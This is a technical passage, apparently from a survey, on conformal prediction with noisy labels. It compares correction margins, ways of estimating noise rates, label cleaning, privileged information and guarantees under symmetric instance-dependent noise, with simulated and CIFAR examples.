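As printed, this condition cannot hold once a class has more than a few examples. Both distribution functions equal 1 at the maximum score, so the left side is zero there, but the right side is positive because δₖ shrinks only like 1/√nₖ. The proof requires the inequality only at scores the method might choose as the threshold. It can hold there with enough data to make the margin smaller than the inflation, but then the corrected threshold is usually the lower one anyway. Bortolotti and colleagues impose the same condition on their own optimistic variant. The support for using these variants with small samples is therefore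 mostly empirical.

### Experiments with separate thresholds

Sesia and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated data with four equally common classes and 50 features. They trained a random forest on 10,000 examples with noisy labels, varied the replacement rate ε from 0 to 0.2 and repeated each experiment 25 times. With a 90% target, plain calibration gave coverage above the target whenever ε was positive, and more calibration data did not make its prediction sets smaller. The corrected prediction sets reached the target and shrank as the calibration data grew. With enough calibration data, the optimistic prediction sets were smaller than both the plain and corrected ones.

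Under the formula for δₖ, the margin shrinks as the calibration set grows. At ε = 0.2, it is about nine points with 1,000 calibration examples and three with 10,000.

They also used CIFAR-10H, in which about 50 people labeled each photograph. They took the original CIFAR-10 labels as the truth and drew one annotator's label at random for each image, which was correct 95.4% of the time. They aimed at marginal coverage and treated the errors as uniform noise with ε = 0.051. Over 50 random splits, with 500 to 9,500 calibration images, plain calibration gave more than 90% coverage. The optimistic method reached 90% with smaller prediction sets, and its advantage grew with the number of calibration images.

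For label-conditional coverage, the method needed many more images to improve noticeably on plain calibration. Under the noise model used, the inflation factor is at most 4.6 points in any class. With 500 images, or 50 per class, the margin is about 11 points, so the correction cannot improve on plain calibration. With 9,500 images, the margin falls to 2.7 points.

### One threshold for all classes

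A user who needs only marginal coverage can pool the classes. Clarkson et al. and Bortolotti et al. both estimate clean coverage at each calibration score, using formulas equivalent to the trace formula. They then set the threshold to the smallest score at which the estimate exceeds the target by a margin.

Clarkson and colleagues' method is Contamination Robust Conformal Prediction, the CRCP of the previous section. It estimates the gap g(q) = F(q) − F̃(q) from the noisy data and takes the smallest rank i for which

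i/(n + 1) + ĝ(S₍ᵢ₎) ≥ 1 − α + C.

Their margin C can be rewritten in terms of the noise matrix. Let aⱼ be the sum of the absolute values in row j of T⁻¹ − I, where I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If every class has a reasonable number of examples, then

C ≈ Σⱼ aⱼ √(π P(Ỹ = j)/n).

A rare class contributes little to this sum, because the square root gets smaller as the class gets rarer. This is the main advantage over running Algorithm 1 for every class. A margin for each class has to account for the poor estimates for the rarest class, even though those estimates hardly affect average coverage.

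If there is no noise, T⁻¹ − I is zero and so is C, and the method becomes ordinary conformal prediction. Clarkson and colleagues point out that the margin in NACP, Penso's method for uniform noise, does not become zero when there is no noise.

However, their proof seems to omit one source of error. For a rank fixed in advance, the noisy coverage at S₍ᵢ₎ averages exactly i/(n + 1) when no scores tie. But CRCP chooses the rank using the scores, so it may favour a rank where chance makes coverage look higher than it is. Sesia and colleagues include c(nₖ) in their margin to account for this error. Adding c(n), which is about 0.6 points with 10,000 examples, to C would close this gap in the proof.

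Bortolotti and colleagues analyse the error in the estimate of clean coverage as a whole, instead of bounding it class by class. Their Theorem 2 guarantees marginal coverage for any margin at least as large as δ*, the average of the largest overestimate across all thresholds. Because δ* depends on the unknown score distributions, they propose three ways to replace it.

For uniform noise, c(n) is claimed to be large enough whatever the number of classes and the noise rate. A margin can plausibly be independent of the number of classes, as NACP's is, but it must depend on the noise rate. As the noise rate ε approaches 1, the recorded labels become unrelated to the true ones, so no fixed number of them is enough to find the right threshold. With ε = 0.9, 1,000 examples and sets that average five labels out of 100, the estimate of clean coverage has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage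 points, whereas c(n) is only two.

The printed formula appears to subtract two errors that should be added. The estimate of clean coverage is 1/(1 − ε) times the noisy coverage, minus ε/(1 − ε) times the relative set size m/K. Each has an error of up to c(n) on average, and nothing ensures that the two cancel. Adding them gives

c(n) × (1 + ε)/(1 − ε),

which is a safe margin. With 10,000 examples and ε = 0.2, it is 0.9 points instead of 0.6.

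For a general noise matrix, Bortolotti and colleagues split the inverse into two parts. The first has a common value on the diagonal plus a constant for each label, and they handle it like uniform noise. The remainder adds a term that grows at worst like √(log(Kn)/n) if, for each recorded class, the absolute values of the remainder's entries have a sum that stays bounded as K grows. If only the individual entries stay bounded, the term can grow like √(K log K/n). With two classes, there is never a remainder. The formula for the first part again combines the coefficients with their signs, but a safe version needs their absolute values.

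The third option uses simulation. For large n, the estimation error behaves like a Gaussian process, a random curve whose values are jointly normal. The method estimates the covariance of this process from the noisy data, generates many such curves and averages their maximum values. The result accounts for the size of the inverse matrix and avoids the loose constants of the second option, but it guarantees coverage only in the limit of large calibration sets.

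The paper also bounds how far coverage can exceed the target. The bound includes an n^(−1/4) term, which is still ten percentage points at n = 10,000, so the bound is of little use for a 90% target with fewer than 10,000 examples.

### How much the margins cost

The table compares the margins, in percentage points, for 10,000 calibration examples. The first two rows assume uniform noise with ε = 0.2 and equally common classes. The other rows use the screening programme, in which 5% of scans are abnormal. For Bortolotti and colleagues, the table gives the safe version with absolute values.

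| Setting | Sesia and colleagues | Clarkson and colleagues | Bortolotti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes | 5.2 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 100 classes | 18 | 8.8 | 0.9 |
| Screening, readers miss 20% of abnormal scans | 7.1 for "abnormal", 0.9 for "normal" | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Screening, readers miss 90% of abnormal scans | 73 for "abnormal" | 4.7 | 13 |

With more classes, each has fewer examples, so the first two methods need larger margins. Clarkson and colleagues' margin grows like √K under uniform noise. Algorithm 1's overall margin also grows roughly like √K, because n* falls in proportion to 1/K while the logarithmic term grows slowly. Once this margin exceeds ten points, as it does with 100 classes, every set must generally contain every label to meet a 90% target, unless the user switches to the optimistic variant.

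In the third row, the rare class largely determines Algorithm 1's margin but barely affects the other two methods. Those two methods have smaller margins, but they guarantee only marginal coverage, which is weaker than Algorithm 1's guarantee.

In the last row, T is close to having no inverse. Readers record 10% of abnormal scans as abnormal, compared with 1% of normal ones, so the two rows of T are nearly alike. One row of T⁻¹ becomes (−10, 11), so each scan recorded as abnormal counts 10 or 11 times in the estimate. This magnifies chance fluctuations in the number of such scans by the same factor, and all three margins rise sharply. No method avoids this, because the labels contain little information about the rare class.

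Penso says that, for a general noise matrix, none of the finite-sample terms "are effective". The third row suggests that this is too pessimistic for marginal coverage when there are few classes and the annotators are reasonably accurate. It is closer to the truth for label-conditional coverage, or when there are many classes or the matrix is nearly singular.

### Results with real labelling errors

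Clarkson and colleagues tested CRCP on CIFAR-10N, in which three workers labeled each photograph. They used a ResNet-18 network, APS scores, a 90% coverage target and 10,000 calibration images, and averaged the results over 25 repetitions. They calculated the noise matrix by comparing the noisy labels with clean ones, which a user would not normally have for the whole dataset.

| Recorded label | Wrong labels | Plain coverage | Plain set size | CRCP coverage | CRCP set size |
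|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three workers | 9.0% | 94.0% | 2.0 | 89.9% | 1.6 |
| First worker | 17.2% | 97.3% | 3.0 | 90.2% | 1.7 |
| Second worker | 18.1% | 97.7% | 3.2 | 90.3% | 1.7 |
| Third worker | 17.6% | 97.3% | 3.0 | 89.8% | 1.6 |
| A wrong label whenever any worker gave one | 40.2% | 99.0% | 5.5 | 91.7% | 2.2 |

The corrected sets stay close to the target even when 40% of the labels are wrong. With correct labels, they would average 1.5 classes. Some images are blurrier than others, so the errors surely depend on the photograph as well as the class, which makes the result better than the theory guarantees.

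The table may not test the method with its full margin. If errors at the 40% rate were uniform, the margin C would be about eight percentage points, and coverage should be near 98%. The observed coverage was 91.7%, which suggests that either the experiment left out the margin or errors tied to particular images happened to offset it.

Bortolotti and colleagues first compared their methods on simulated data with a two-level noise model, in which the labels form groups and a second parameter, ν, controls how far the errors depart from uniform noise. With four classes, all their versions gave smaller prediction sets as the calibration set grew, while plain calibration stayed too conservative. As ν increased, the version based on simulated curves began to outperform the one with a finite-sample margin. With more classes, strong noise and few examples, the version with the finite-sample margin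 gave larger sets than plain calibration, but the version based on simulated curves and the optimistic variant gave smaller ones.

On CIFAR-10H, they ran 250 random splits with 500 to 9,500 calibration images. Like Sesia and colleagues, they modelled the errors as uniform noise, so this experiment does not test the correction for unequal error rates. Their optimistic method reached 90% marginal coverage with smaller sets than plain calibration. Below about 1,000 images, its sets were also much smaller than those from Sesia and colleagues' label-conditional method. With close to 10,000 images the difference was modest, and they suggest that the label-conditional method's stronger guarantee may then be worth having.

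Their other real dataset, BigEarthNet, does have strongly unequal errors. It consists of satellite images of 1.2-kilometre squares of land. Bortolotti and colleagues used the original land-cover labels as the noisy ones and a later, corrected version as the clean ones. They grouped the labels into six classes, with frequencies from 0.1% to 69%. Most errors affected farmland and mixed land, which were often originally labelled urban. The researchers estimated the noise matrix from training images with both kinds of label and used up to 19,500 images for calibration.

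Plain calibration was only slightly too conservative on these images, with coverage below about 92%. The marginal correction brought coverage closer to 90%, but the average set shrank by only a few hundredths of a label, from about 1.3. The label-conditional method gave much larger sets, especially with little data. Even 19,500 images contain only about 20 from the rarest class, and with 20 examples c(nₖ) alone is 13 percentage points. A correction for that class therefore cannot improve on plain calibration at a 90% target, however accurate the noise matrix is.

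## Where does the noise rate come from, and what if it is wrong?

The corrected algorithms need the noise rate, which is known in advance only when people randomise their own labels for privacy. Otherwise, estimating it usually requires at least a small sample of clean labels, for example from a specialist who rereads a few hundred scans.

### Estimating the noise from a small clean sample

If the specialist rechecks scans that already have recorded labels, the user can count how often the original readers recorded each true class as each of the other classes. Sesia and colleagues describe a method that also works when the clean and noisy labels belong to different examples.

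1. Train a classifier on part of the noisy data.
2. On other noisy data, find how often the classifier predicts each class k among the examples recorded as class l. These shares form a table Q̃.
3. On the clean sample, find the same shares among the examples that truly belong to class l. These form a table Q.
4. Compute V = QQ̃⁻¹. This matrix holds the weights that the corrected thresholds for each class need.

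If errors depend only on the true class, M mixes the classifier's predictions just as it mixed the scores in the previous section, so Q̃ = MQ and V = M⁻¹. The classifier can be inaccurate, but Q̃ must be invertible, and it is not if the predictions do not distinguish the recorded classes.

In the screening programme, suppose the classifier flags 73.7% of the scans recorded as abnormal, 5.9% of those recorded as normal and, in the clean sample, 90% of the truly abnormal ones. The two weights for the label "abnormal" add up to 1 and must reproduce the 90%:

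w × 73.7% + (1 − w) × 5.9% = 90%.

This gives w = 1.24 and 1 − w = −0.24, the same weights as in the previous section. But a clean sample of 200 scans contains only about ten abnormal ones. If the classifier happens to flag eight of the ten instead of nine, w falls to 1.09, and a threshold that covers 95% of abnormal scans appears to cover 85%. If it flags all ten, the estimated coverage is 105%.

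Uniform noise is much easier to estimate because it has only one unknown. A classifier that matches a share a of the clean labels matches a share ã = (1 − ε)a + ε/K of the noisy ones, so

ε = (a − ã)/(a − 1/K).

In Einbinder and colleagues' CIFAR-10H experiment, the classifier matched 93% of the clean labels and 90% of the noisy ones, which gives ε of about 3.6%. About 5% of the labels were wrong, which would mean ε = 5.6% if the errors were uniform. The estimates differ because annotators tend to make mistakes on the same images as the classifier. The lower estimate is better for correcting the threshold because it measures how much the errors reduce agreement with the model's top label, and most prediction sets on these images contain little besides that label. Subtracting 5.6% would lower the threshold too far.

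### Using the estimate as it is, or allowing for its error

The simplest approach is to use the estimated weights in Sesia and colleagues' Algorithm 1 as if they were exact. This "plug-in" version has no full guarantee, because the coverage theorem assumes the correct matrix.

Algorithm 2 of Sesia and colleagues does guarantee coverage of at least 1 − α for every true class, provided that the label errors depend only on the true class. It takes a range for each off-diagonal entry of V, computed by a bootstrap on the clean sample, and all the true values must lie in their ranges with probability at least 1 − α_V. Sesia and colleagues suggest α_V = 0.01. The algorithm then replaces the estimated coverage inflation factor with a pessimistic value and enlarges the safety margin, partly to cover the chance α_V that some range misses its true value.

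The screening example shows how pessimistic this can be. At the threshold used in the previous section, the two recorded groups differ by 67.8 points in how often they get the label "abnormal", so the true inflation factor is 0.241 × 67.8 = 16.3 points. With 130 truly abnormal scans in the clean sample, a 99% interval for the negative weight runs from about −0.34 to −0.14, so the factor should lie between 9.5 and 23 points. Algorithm 2 starts from 9.5 points, then subtracts the interval's width times the 67.8-point difference, or 13.6 points. The result is −4 points, which would mean that the noise reduced coverage.

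That subtraction is necessary only if the label scores lower on scans recorded as normal. Here it clearly scores higher, so 9.5 points is already safe. An algorithm that used the least favourable weight in the interval would therefore be less conservative and keep the same guarantee, at least for two classes.

In simulations with two classes and uniform noise, Sesia and colleagues found that the plug-in version performed almost as well as the algorithm with the true noise rate. The confidence-region version gave much smaller sets than plain calibration only when the clean sample was large, even though they helped it by setting the upper end of its interval for ε to the true value. More noisy labels do not solve the problem, because the width of the interval depends mainly on the number of clean labels.

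They also tried the plug-in version on CIFAR-10H, aiming for 90% marginal coverage. They used a tenth as many clean images as calibration images, between 50 and 950. The sets reached the target and were smaller than those from plain calibration. These tests all used the optimistic variants and noise models with one or two parameters. A full noise matrix for ten classes has 90 free entries, too many to estimate from 50 clean images.

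### Overstating random noise is the dangerous error

Suppose the true rate of uniform noise is ε but the user assumes e. The correction then picks the threshold at which noisy coverage equals (1 − e)(1 − α) + e m/K, where m is the average set size. Putting this into the identity for uniform noise gives the true coverage:

clean coverage = 1 − α − (e − ε)/(1 − ε) × (1 − α − m/K).

With 100 classes, a true noise rate of 0.2, a 90% coverage target and prediction sets that average three labels, each percentage point of error in the assumed noise rate shifts coverage by about 1.1 points. Assuming a rate of 0.25 gives 84.6% coverage, and assuming 0.15 gives 95.4%.

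Holding the set size at three conceals how much the second mistake enlarges the sets, since a higher threshold admits more labels. In the illustrative table for NACP, which had the same number of classes and noise rate, assuming a noise rate of 0.15 would increase the average set from three labels to about ten. A user would notice sets that large, but without clean labels would not notice the 84.6% coverage from the first mistake, because the sets would be small and the estimated coverage would be exactly 90%.

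The same pattern appears with numerical answers. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) reports tests in which a corrected method used the wrong noise level. Assuming too little noise gave wide intervals and coverage above the target, and assuming too much had the opposite effect.

When label errors reduce coverage, however, the dangerous mistake is to understate them. In the message filter, reviewers miss 60% of unsafe messages, and the lower threshold gives 90% coverage. A user who believes reviewers miss 40% would estimate 93.3% coverage and might accept that threshold for a 93% target. If the user believed reviewers miss 80%, they would estimate 80% coverage and choose a higher threshold than necessary.

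### Estimating the noise without clean labels

Penso and colleagues state that a user can estimate the rate of uniform noise accurately enough from the noisy training labels, and they cite three methods for doing so. Any such method needs a further assumption, because different noise rates can produce the same recorded labels. For example, if reviewers flag a certain kind of message as unsafe 40% of the time, all messages of that kind may be unsafe and the reviewers may miss 60% of them, or only 40% may be unsafe and the reviewers may make no mistakes.

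One common assumption is that some inputs, called anchor points, belong to one class with certainty, so any disagreement among their labels must come from the annotators. If even the clearest inputs are slightly ambiguous, the user mistakes this ambiguity for noise. Suppose there are 100 classes, ε = 0.2, and the clearest images belong to their most likely class with probability 95%. The recorded label then matches that class 76.2% of the time, and the user infers a noise rate of 24%. With that estimate, coverage in the example above would fall to about 85.6%. Apart from sampling error, a failed anchor assumption always overstates uniform noise, which lowers coverage.

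Noisy data can at least rule out large overstatements. True coverage never exceeds 100%, so under uniform noise the identity implies

ε ≤ (1 − F̃(q))/(1 − m(q)/K)

at every threshold q. In the NACP table, the sets at the highest threshold contain 90% of the recorded labels and average 52 of the 100 classes. This gives a limit of 0.10/0.48 = 20.8%, so the user could reject an assumed rate of 25% without any clean labels. The limit is close to the true rate whenever some threshold gives nearly complete coverage with sets well short of all K labels.

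### Calibrating on the clean labels alone

A user who has clean labels can also ignore the noisy ones and run ordinary conformal prediction on the clean sample. The guarantee is then exact on average and requires no noise model, but coverage varies more from one small calibration set to another. The table shows this variation for a 90% target and scores without ties.

| Clean labels | Average coverage | Standard deviation between calibration sets |
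|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90.5% | 6.3 points |
| 50 | 90.2% | 4.1 points |
| 100 | 90.1% | 3.0 points |
| 500 | 90.0% | 1.3 points |

With 100 clean labels, roughly one calibration set in 20 gives coverage below 85%. To match this precision in the 100-class example, a user who corrects for noise must know ε to within about 2.8 points. At ε = 0.2, rechecking 100 recorded labels and counting the mistakes is not precise enough, because the estimated rate has a standard error of 4 points, and an error of that size shifts coverage by 4.4 points. The 100 clean labels are therefore more useful for direct calibration. At ε = 0.05, the same count leads to an error of only 2 points in coverage, so correcting a large noisy set is better.

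If each class has its own threshold, each row of the table applies to a single class. A 90% target requires at least nine clean labels per class, so 1,000 equally common classes require at least 9,000, and 100 per class takes 100,000. Sesia and colleagues give this as a reason to model the noise instead. If the errors are uniform, clean labels from all classes help to estimate a single noise rate, which is then used to correct every threshold.

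For marginal coverage, the number of classes does not affect the standard deviations in the table, but with more classes the same variation in coverage can have a larger effect on the size of the prediction sets. In the NACP example with 100 classes, a threshold that happens to give 94% coverage instead of 90% raises the average set size from three labels to eight.

### Auditing coverage

The user can also use a clean sample to check a threshold chosen by another method, by building prediction sets for the clean examples and counting how many contain the true label. With 200 examples and coverage near 90%, the standard error of the estimated coverage is √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or about 2.1 percentage points. This check requires examples that were not used to choose the threshold, because a 90% threshold set on 100 clean scores without ties always covers 91 of those same 100 labels, whatever its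 coverage on new data.

An audit of this size detects serious failures but not small ones. Suppose the user raises an alarm when the sets contain 172 or fewer of the 200 true labels. If true coverage is 90%, this happens about 4% of the time. If it is 85%, this happens about 70% of the time. Showing that coverage is at least 90% is harder. To conclude this with 95% confidence, the user needs at least 188 covered labels out of 200.

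A random audit also gives an imprecise estimate of the noise rate for rare classes. In the screening programme, 200 random scans include about ten abnormal ones, so the standard error of the estimate for that class is more than nine percentage points. Auditing only the scans recorded as abnormal would not help, because it would leave out the abnormal scans that readers missed.

If the rechecked examples also have recorded labels, the user can combine the clean labels with a large noisy set. The noisy set gives a precise estimate of noisy coverage, so the rechecked examples are needed only to estimate the gap between clean and noisy coverage. With 200 rechecked examples, the standard error of the estimated gap is at most 0.7 percentage points if 1% of the labels are wrong, and at most 1.6 if 5% are wrong. This method needs no noise model, and the label errors can depend on the input in any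 way. If more than about 10% of the labels are wrong, using the clean labels alone can be more precise.

### Removing suspicious labels first

A user can also try to remove the wrong labels before calibration instead of correcting the threshold. *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (Liu, Jin and Han, 2026) proposes a method that needs no clean labels. It draws many random subsets of the data, including each example with a fixed probability, and measures a classifier's cross-validation error on each subset. For each example, it then averages the error over all the subsets that contain that example. This average is slightly higher when the example's label is wrong.

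With 1,000 examples and an inclusion probability of 0.4, a wrong label raises the average share of wrong labels in the subsets that include it by only 0.0015. Liu and colleagues drew two million subsets to show the difference. The algorithm finds a cut-off between the two groups, deletes the worse half of the examples above it and repeats until the cross-validation error stops falling. The theory assumes that wrong labels occur on the same kinds of input as correct ones.

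On CIFAR-10H, this reduced the share of wrong labels from 4.6% to below 0.9%. With a 90% coverage target, calibrating on the cleaned labels gave smaller prediction sets than calibrating on the original ones, and coverage stayed above 90%. The sets were smaller than those from Sesia and colleagues' method with 500 or 3,500 calibration images, and slightly larger with 6,500 or 9,500. Coverage was higher than with that method at all four sizes. Liu and colleagues count this as an advantage, but coverage above the target usually means that the sets could be smaller.

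Cleaning carries no coverage guarantee, because the examples that remain are no longer a random sample. Wang (2026), in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, describes the removal of suspicious calibration points as "conditioning rather than purification". Let A be the score of a correctly labelled example, let R be 1 if the filter keeps it and 0 otherwise, and let r be the probability that the filter keeps it. Among correctly labelled examples, filtering changes the share of scores at or below t by

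Cov(1{A ≤ t}, R)/r.

Filtering does not change coverage if the filter ignores how well the model fits the example. But if the filter deletes the 5% of correct labels with the highest scores, a threshold that covers 90% of the remaining correct labels covers only 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of all true labels. Wang recommends filters that use only the inputs, since these are less likely to favour low scores. But such filters cannot detect wrong labels on ordinary inputs, so cleaning label noise requires a filter that uses the label, which risks removing hard cases.

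Deleting every wrong label can still leave coverage below the target. Suppose 80% of images are easy, with correct labels and scores of zero. The other 20% are hard, with true-label scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and annotators mislabel half of them at random. After the user deletes the wrong labels, hard images make up only one ninth of the calibration set. The threshold for 90% coverage is then 0.1, and coverage on new images is 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 82%. With correct labels for all images, the threshold would have been 0.5.

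Feldman and Romano (2024) observed this problem on CIFAR-10N in *Robust Conformal Prediction Using Privileged Information*. Calibrating on one annotator's labels gave coverage above the 90% target, while calibrating on only the images that the annotator had labelled correctly gave coverage below it.

### Using information about the annotators

In the example with hard images, the user can repair the threshold by counting each correctly labelled hard image twice, because annotators mislabelled half of them. Feldman and Romano generalise this idea with privileged information, Z, which is available for the calibration examples but not for new inputs. For CIFAR-10N, they used the time an annotator took and the number of different labels that three annotators gave. Each correctly labelled example gets the weight

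w(z) = P(label correct)/P(label correct | Z = z).

This works if, among examples with the same Z, whether the label is correct is independent of the input and its true class. The user must also know which calibration labels are correct. A specialist may find it easier to check whether labels are correct than to supply the right label for every mistake.

Ordinary conformal prediction accounts for the test example through the "+1" in the rank formula. The weighted version replaces this 1 with the test example's own weight, which depends on its Z. The user does not have that Z, so Feldman and Romano's method, privileged conformal prediction, treats each calibration example in turn as the test example and computes a weighted threshold at the level 1 − α + β, for a small β such as 0.01. The final threshold is the (1 − β) quantile of these thresholds. They prove that coverage is at least 1 − α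 if the weights are correct. On CIFAR-10N, where they had to estimate the weights, coverage was slightly above 90%.

Feldman and colleagues later studied weights that are wrong by the same amount for every example. Adding a constant makes the weights more equal, which moves the threshold towards the unweighted one. With the hard images, the correct weights are 0.9 for easy images and 1.8 for hard ones. Adding 0.9 to both reduces their ratio from 2 to 1.5, and coverage falls to about 87%. When unweighted calibration already covers too much, adding a constant does not harm coverage.

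They also propose a method for numerical labels that does not need these weights. A second model predicts each missing or wrong label from the input and Z, and the method adds an error drawn at random from examples with similar Z. Without this error, the predicted labels would vary less than real ones, and the intervals would be too narrow. In tests on five datasets with 20% of the labels deleted, filling the gaps with predictions alone gave less than 90% coverage. Adding the random errors restored 90% coverage, as did privileged conformal prediction. *Conformal Inference For Missing Data under Multiple Robust Learning* (2025) also handles missing labels, by reweighting the scores of the labelled examples so that they represent the whole calibration set.

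A user who does not know which assumptions to trust can return every answer that appears in at least one of three sets: the one from unweighted calibration on correct labels, the one from privileged conformal prediction and the one from imputation. Feldman and colleagues prove that this union reaches the target coverage if the assumptions behind any one of the three methods hold. In a simulation, they broke the methods in different combinations. Coverage was at or not far above 90% when at least one method worked, and below 90% when all three were broken.

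## What survives when the errors depend on the input and cannot be identified?

The algorithms that subtract label noise assume that errors depend only on the true class, and they require the rate of each kind of error. In practice, some inputs are mislabeled more often than others, and the user may not know which inputs or how often.

Suppose a model reads chest scans and classifies infections as bacterial or viral. Clinicians record one kind of scan as "bacterial" 60% of the time. As with the flagged messages in the previous section, these records fit two explanations equally well, however many scans the user collects. Either all these infections are bacterial and the clinicians get 40% of them wrong, or 60% are bacterial and the clinicians, who also see a lab result that the model does not, always record the right answer.

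### Why noisy labels do not determine the clean probabilities

Let η(x) be the clean probability that scan x shows a bacterial infection, and η̃(x) the probability that a clinician records it as bacterial. Write ρ₁(x) for the chance that a clinician mislabels a bacterial infection and ρ₀(x) for the chance of mislabelling a viral one. The two probabilities are related by a formula from Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*:

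η̃(x) = (1 − ρ₁(x)) η(x) + ρ₀(x) (1 − η(x)).

The user can estimate only the left side. The right side has three unknowns, all of which can change from one input to the next. Even if clinicians mislabel both classes at the same rate ρ below 50%, a noisy probability of 0.6 is consistent with every η from 0.6 to 1. Each η in that range implies an error rate of ρ = (η − 0.6)/(2η − 1). For example, if 80% of the infections are bacterial (η = 0.8), clinicians mislabel a third of the infections.

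The right threshold is just as uncertain, because no calculation on the noisy labels can determine it. Suppose 80% of scans are clear and 20% are unclear, and clinicians record the more likely diagnosis for 95% of the clear scans and 60% of the unclear ones. If these records contain no errors, sets that hold only the more likely diagnosis cover 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88% of true labels, so a 90% target requires both labels on the unclear scans. If the more likely diagnosis is instead always the true one, the same single-label sets cover 100%, and the second label is unnecessary.

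Unknown error rates are a problem even when they do not depend on the input. In *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates*, Bakshi and Maity (2023) study class-dependent noise where the user knows how common each true class is. They find that the noisy data determine the most likely true label at every input only when there are two classes and they are equally common.

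If 30% of infections are bacterial but clinicians record 40% as bacterial, they might be mislabeling 20% of viral infections and 13% of bacterial ones, or 25% of both. Both pairs of error rates are consistent with these totals. But for a scan that clinicians record as bacterial 52% of the time, the probability that the infection is actually bacterial is 48% under the first pair and 54% under the second, so the more likely diagnosis changes.

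In Bakshi and Maity's simulation, when the classes were balanced, a classifier that reweighted the recorded classes matched one trained on clean labels. When one class made up 35% of the data, a gap between the two classifiers remained even with large samples.

Some candidate error rates can be ruled out. In *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021), a noise matrix fits the data if every noisy posterior is a weighted average of the matrix's rows. With two classes, η̃ must therefore always lie between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₁. The paper then selects one matrix by assuming that each class has anchor points. If the error rates can vary with the input, each input has its own matrix, and the anchor points give no information about the matrices at other inputs.

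A second opinion on the same patient can help reveal label errors. If every unclear infection is bacterial and each clinician independently gets 40% wrong, two clinicians will disagree on 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of these patients, whereas clinicians who are always right never disagree. This works only if their errors are independent, because two clinicians who trust the same misleading shadow on the scan will agree even when they are wrong.

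### Two classes with equal error rates

Coverage needs less information than the clean probabilities do. Suppose there are two classes and, at each input, annotators are equally likely to mislabel either one. The error rate ρ(x) may vary between inputs in any way, as long as it stays below one half. Setting both rates to ρ(x) in the formula above and subtracting ½ from each side gives

η̃(x) − ½ = (1 − 2ρ(x)) (η(x) − ½).

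Because the factor 1 − 2ρ(x) is positive and at most 1, the noise can move the probability toward ½ but never past it. The more likely clean label is therefore also the more likely noisy label.

Now take any prediction set that contains the more likely label whenever it contains exactly one. There are three cases at each input:

- An empty set covers neither the clean nor the noisy label.
- A set with both labels always covers both.
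- A set with only the more likely label covers the clean label with probability ½ + |η − ½| and the noisy label with probability ½ + (1 − 2ρ)|η − ½|. The first is larger by 2ρ|η − ½|.

Clean coverage is therefore at least as high as noisy coverage at every input. Calibration on noisy labels keeps average noisy coverage at 1 − α or above, so average clean coverage is at least 1 − α too. The user does not need to know or estimate ρ(x).

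This is a special case of the theorem for dispersive noise, whose conditions apply separately at each input. Einbinder and colleagues remark that their results for numerical answers and for images with several labels allow the noise to depend on the input, but do not say so for ordinary classification. Menon and colleagues study the same noise but do not consider prediction sets. The coverage result follows from combining the two papers, though neither states it.

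In the scan example, a model that matches the recorded frequencies gives the more likely diagnosis an HPS score of 0.05 on clear scans and 0.4 on unclear ones. The less likely diagnosis scores 0.95 and 0.6, respectively. For a 90% target and a large calibration set, the threshold is 0.6, because 88% of recorded labels score 0.4 or less and 96% score 0.6 or less. The prediction set therefore contains one diagnosis for clear scans and both for unclear ones. The table shows the coverage under different explanations of the same records.

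| What explains the disagreement in the records | Noisy coverage | Clean coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No errors; some cases are truly uncertain from the scan | 96% | 96% |
| Errors on half of the 5% of clear scans recorded against the more likely diagnosis, which is true for 97.5% of clear scans | 96% | 98% |
| Errors only; the more likely diagnosis is always true | 96% | 100% |

Clean coverage must lie between 96% and 100%. The user cannot narrow this range, but every value in it meets the target.

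No other method based on the noisy labels can safely target lower coverage either, because these assumptions allow for records with no errors. A method that is valid for all symmetric error rates must be valid in that case too, so it must cover the recorded labels at the target rate. Ordinary calibration already targets exactly this rate, so a correction for unknown symmetric noise cannot safely lower it.

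The guarantee does not ensure that patients with the most uncertain diagnoses get the larger sets. Suppose one kind of infection is bacterial with probability 90% and clinicians mislabel 40% of cases, while another is bacterial with probability 70% and clinicians make no mistakes. The noisy probabilities are 58% and 70%, so the first kind gets a second label sooner even though its diagnosis is more certain. Menon and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, the noisy probabilities rank inputs correctly if errors become more frequent as η approaches ½. Human mistakes plausibly follow this pattern, since people tend to err on hard cases.

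### Can a model learn the boundary from noisy labels?

The proof requires the model's predictions to be on the correct side of the decision boundary, where η = ½. Since symmetric noise does not move the boundary, a flexible enough model can learn it from noisy labels alone.

Menon and colleagues also bound the effect of an imperfect model. A classifier's excess error is its error rate minus the lowest rate any classifier could achieve. If the label error rate never exceeds ρ_max, the classifier's excess error on clean labels is at most its excess error on noisy labels divided by 1 − 2ρ_max. With ρ_max = 0.4, a classifier within half a percentage point of the best possible error rate on noisy labels is within 2.5 points of the best possible on clean ones.

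The loss of coverage is smaller than the excess error. Where a single-label set contains the wrong label, the mistake adds |2η − 1| to the clean excess error but puts clean coverage only ρ|2η − 1| below noisy coverage. The sets therefore lose at most 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 point of coverage.

Menon and colleagues tested this kind of learning on handwritten sixes and sevens. They removed the examples near the boundary between the two digits, then flipped training labels more often for digits closer to it. Their preferred algorithm, the Isotron, fits a linear score and a rising curve that converts the score into a probability. With 30% of the training labels flipped, it classified 95.7% of clean test digits correctly, compared with 94.5% for a standard linear method. With 45% flipped, the figures were 80.9% and 68.7%. The boundary was the same at 45%, but so much noise made it hard to find with a limited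 number of examples.

Label noise can keep some models from reaching the lowest possible error rate, however much data they have. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, simulated two overlapping classes, one of which made up 90% of the data, and flipped 30% of the labels at random. As the training set grew, nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines came close to the lowest possible error rate, 7%. Linear discriminant analysis, the best method on clean labels, stayed above that rate because it fits a bell-shaped distribution to each recorded class, and mislabelled examples distort those distributions.

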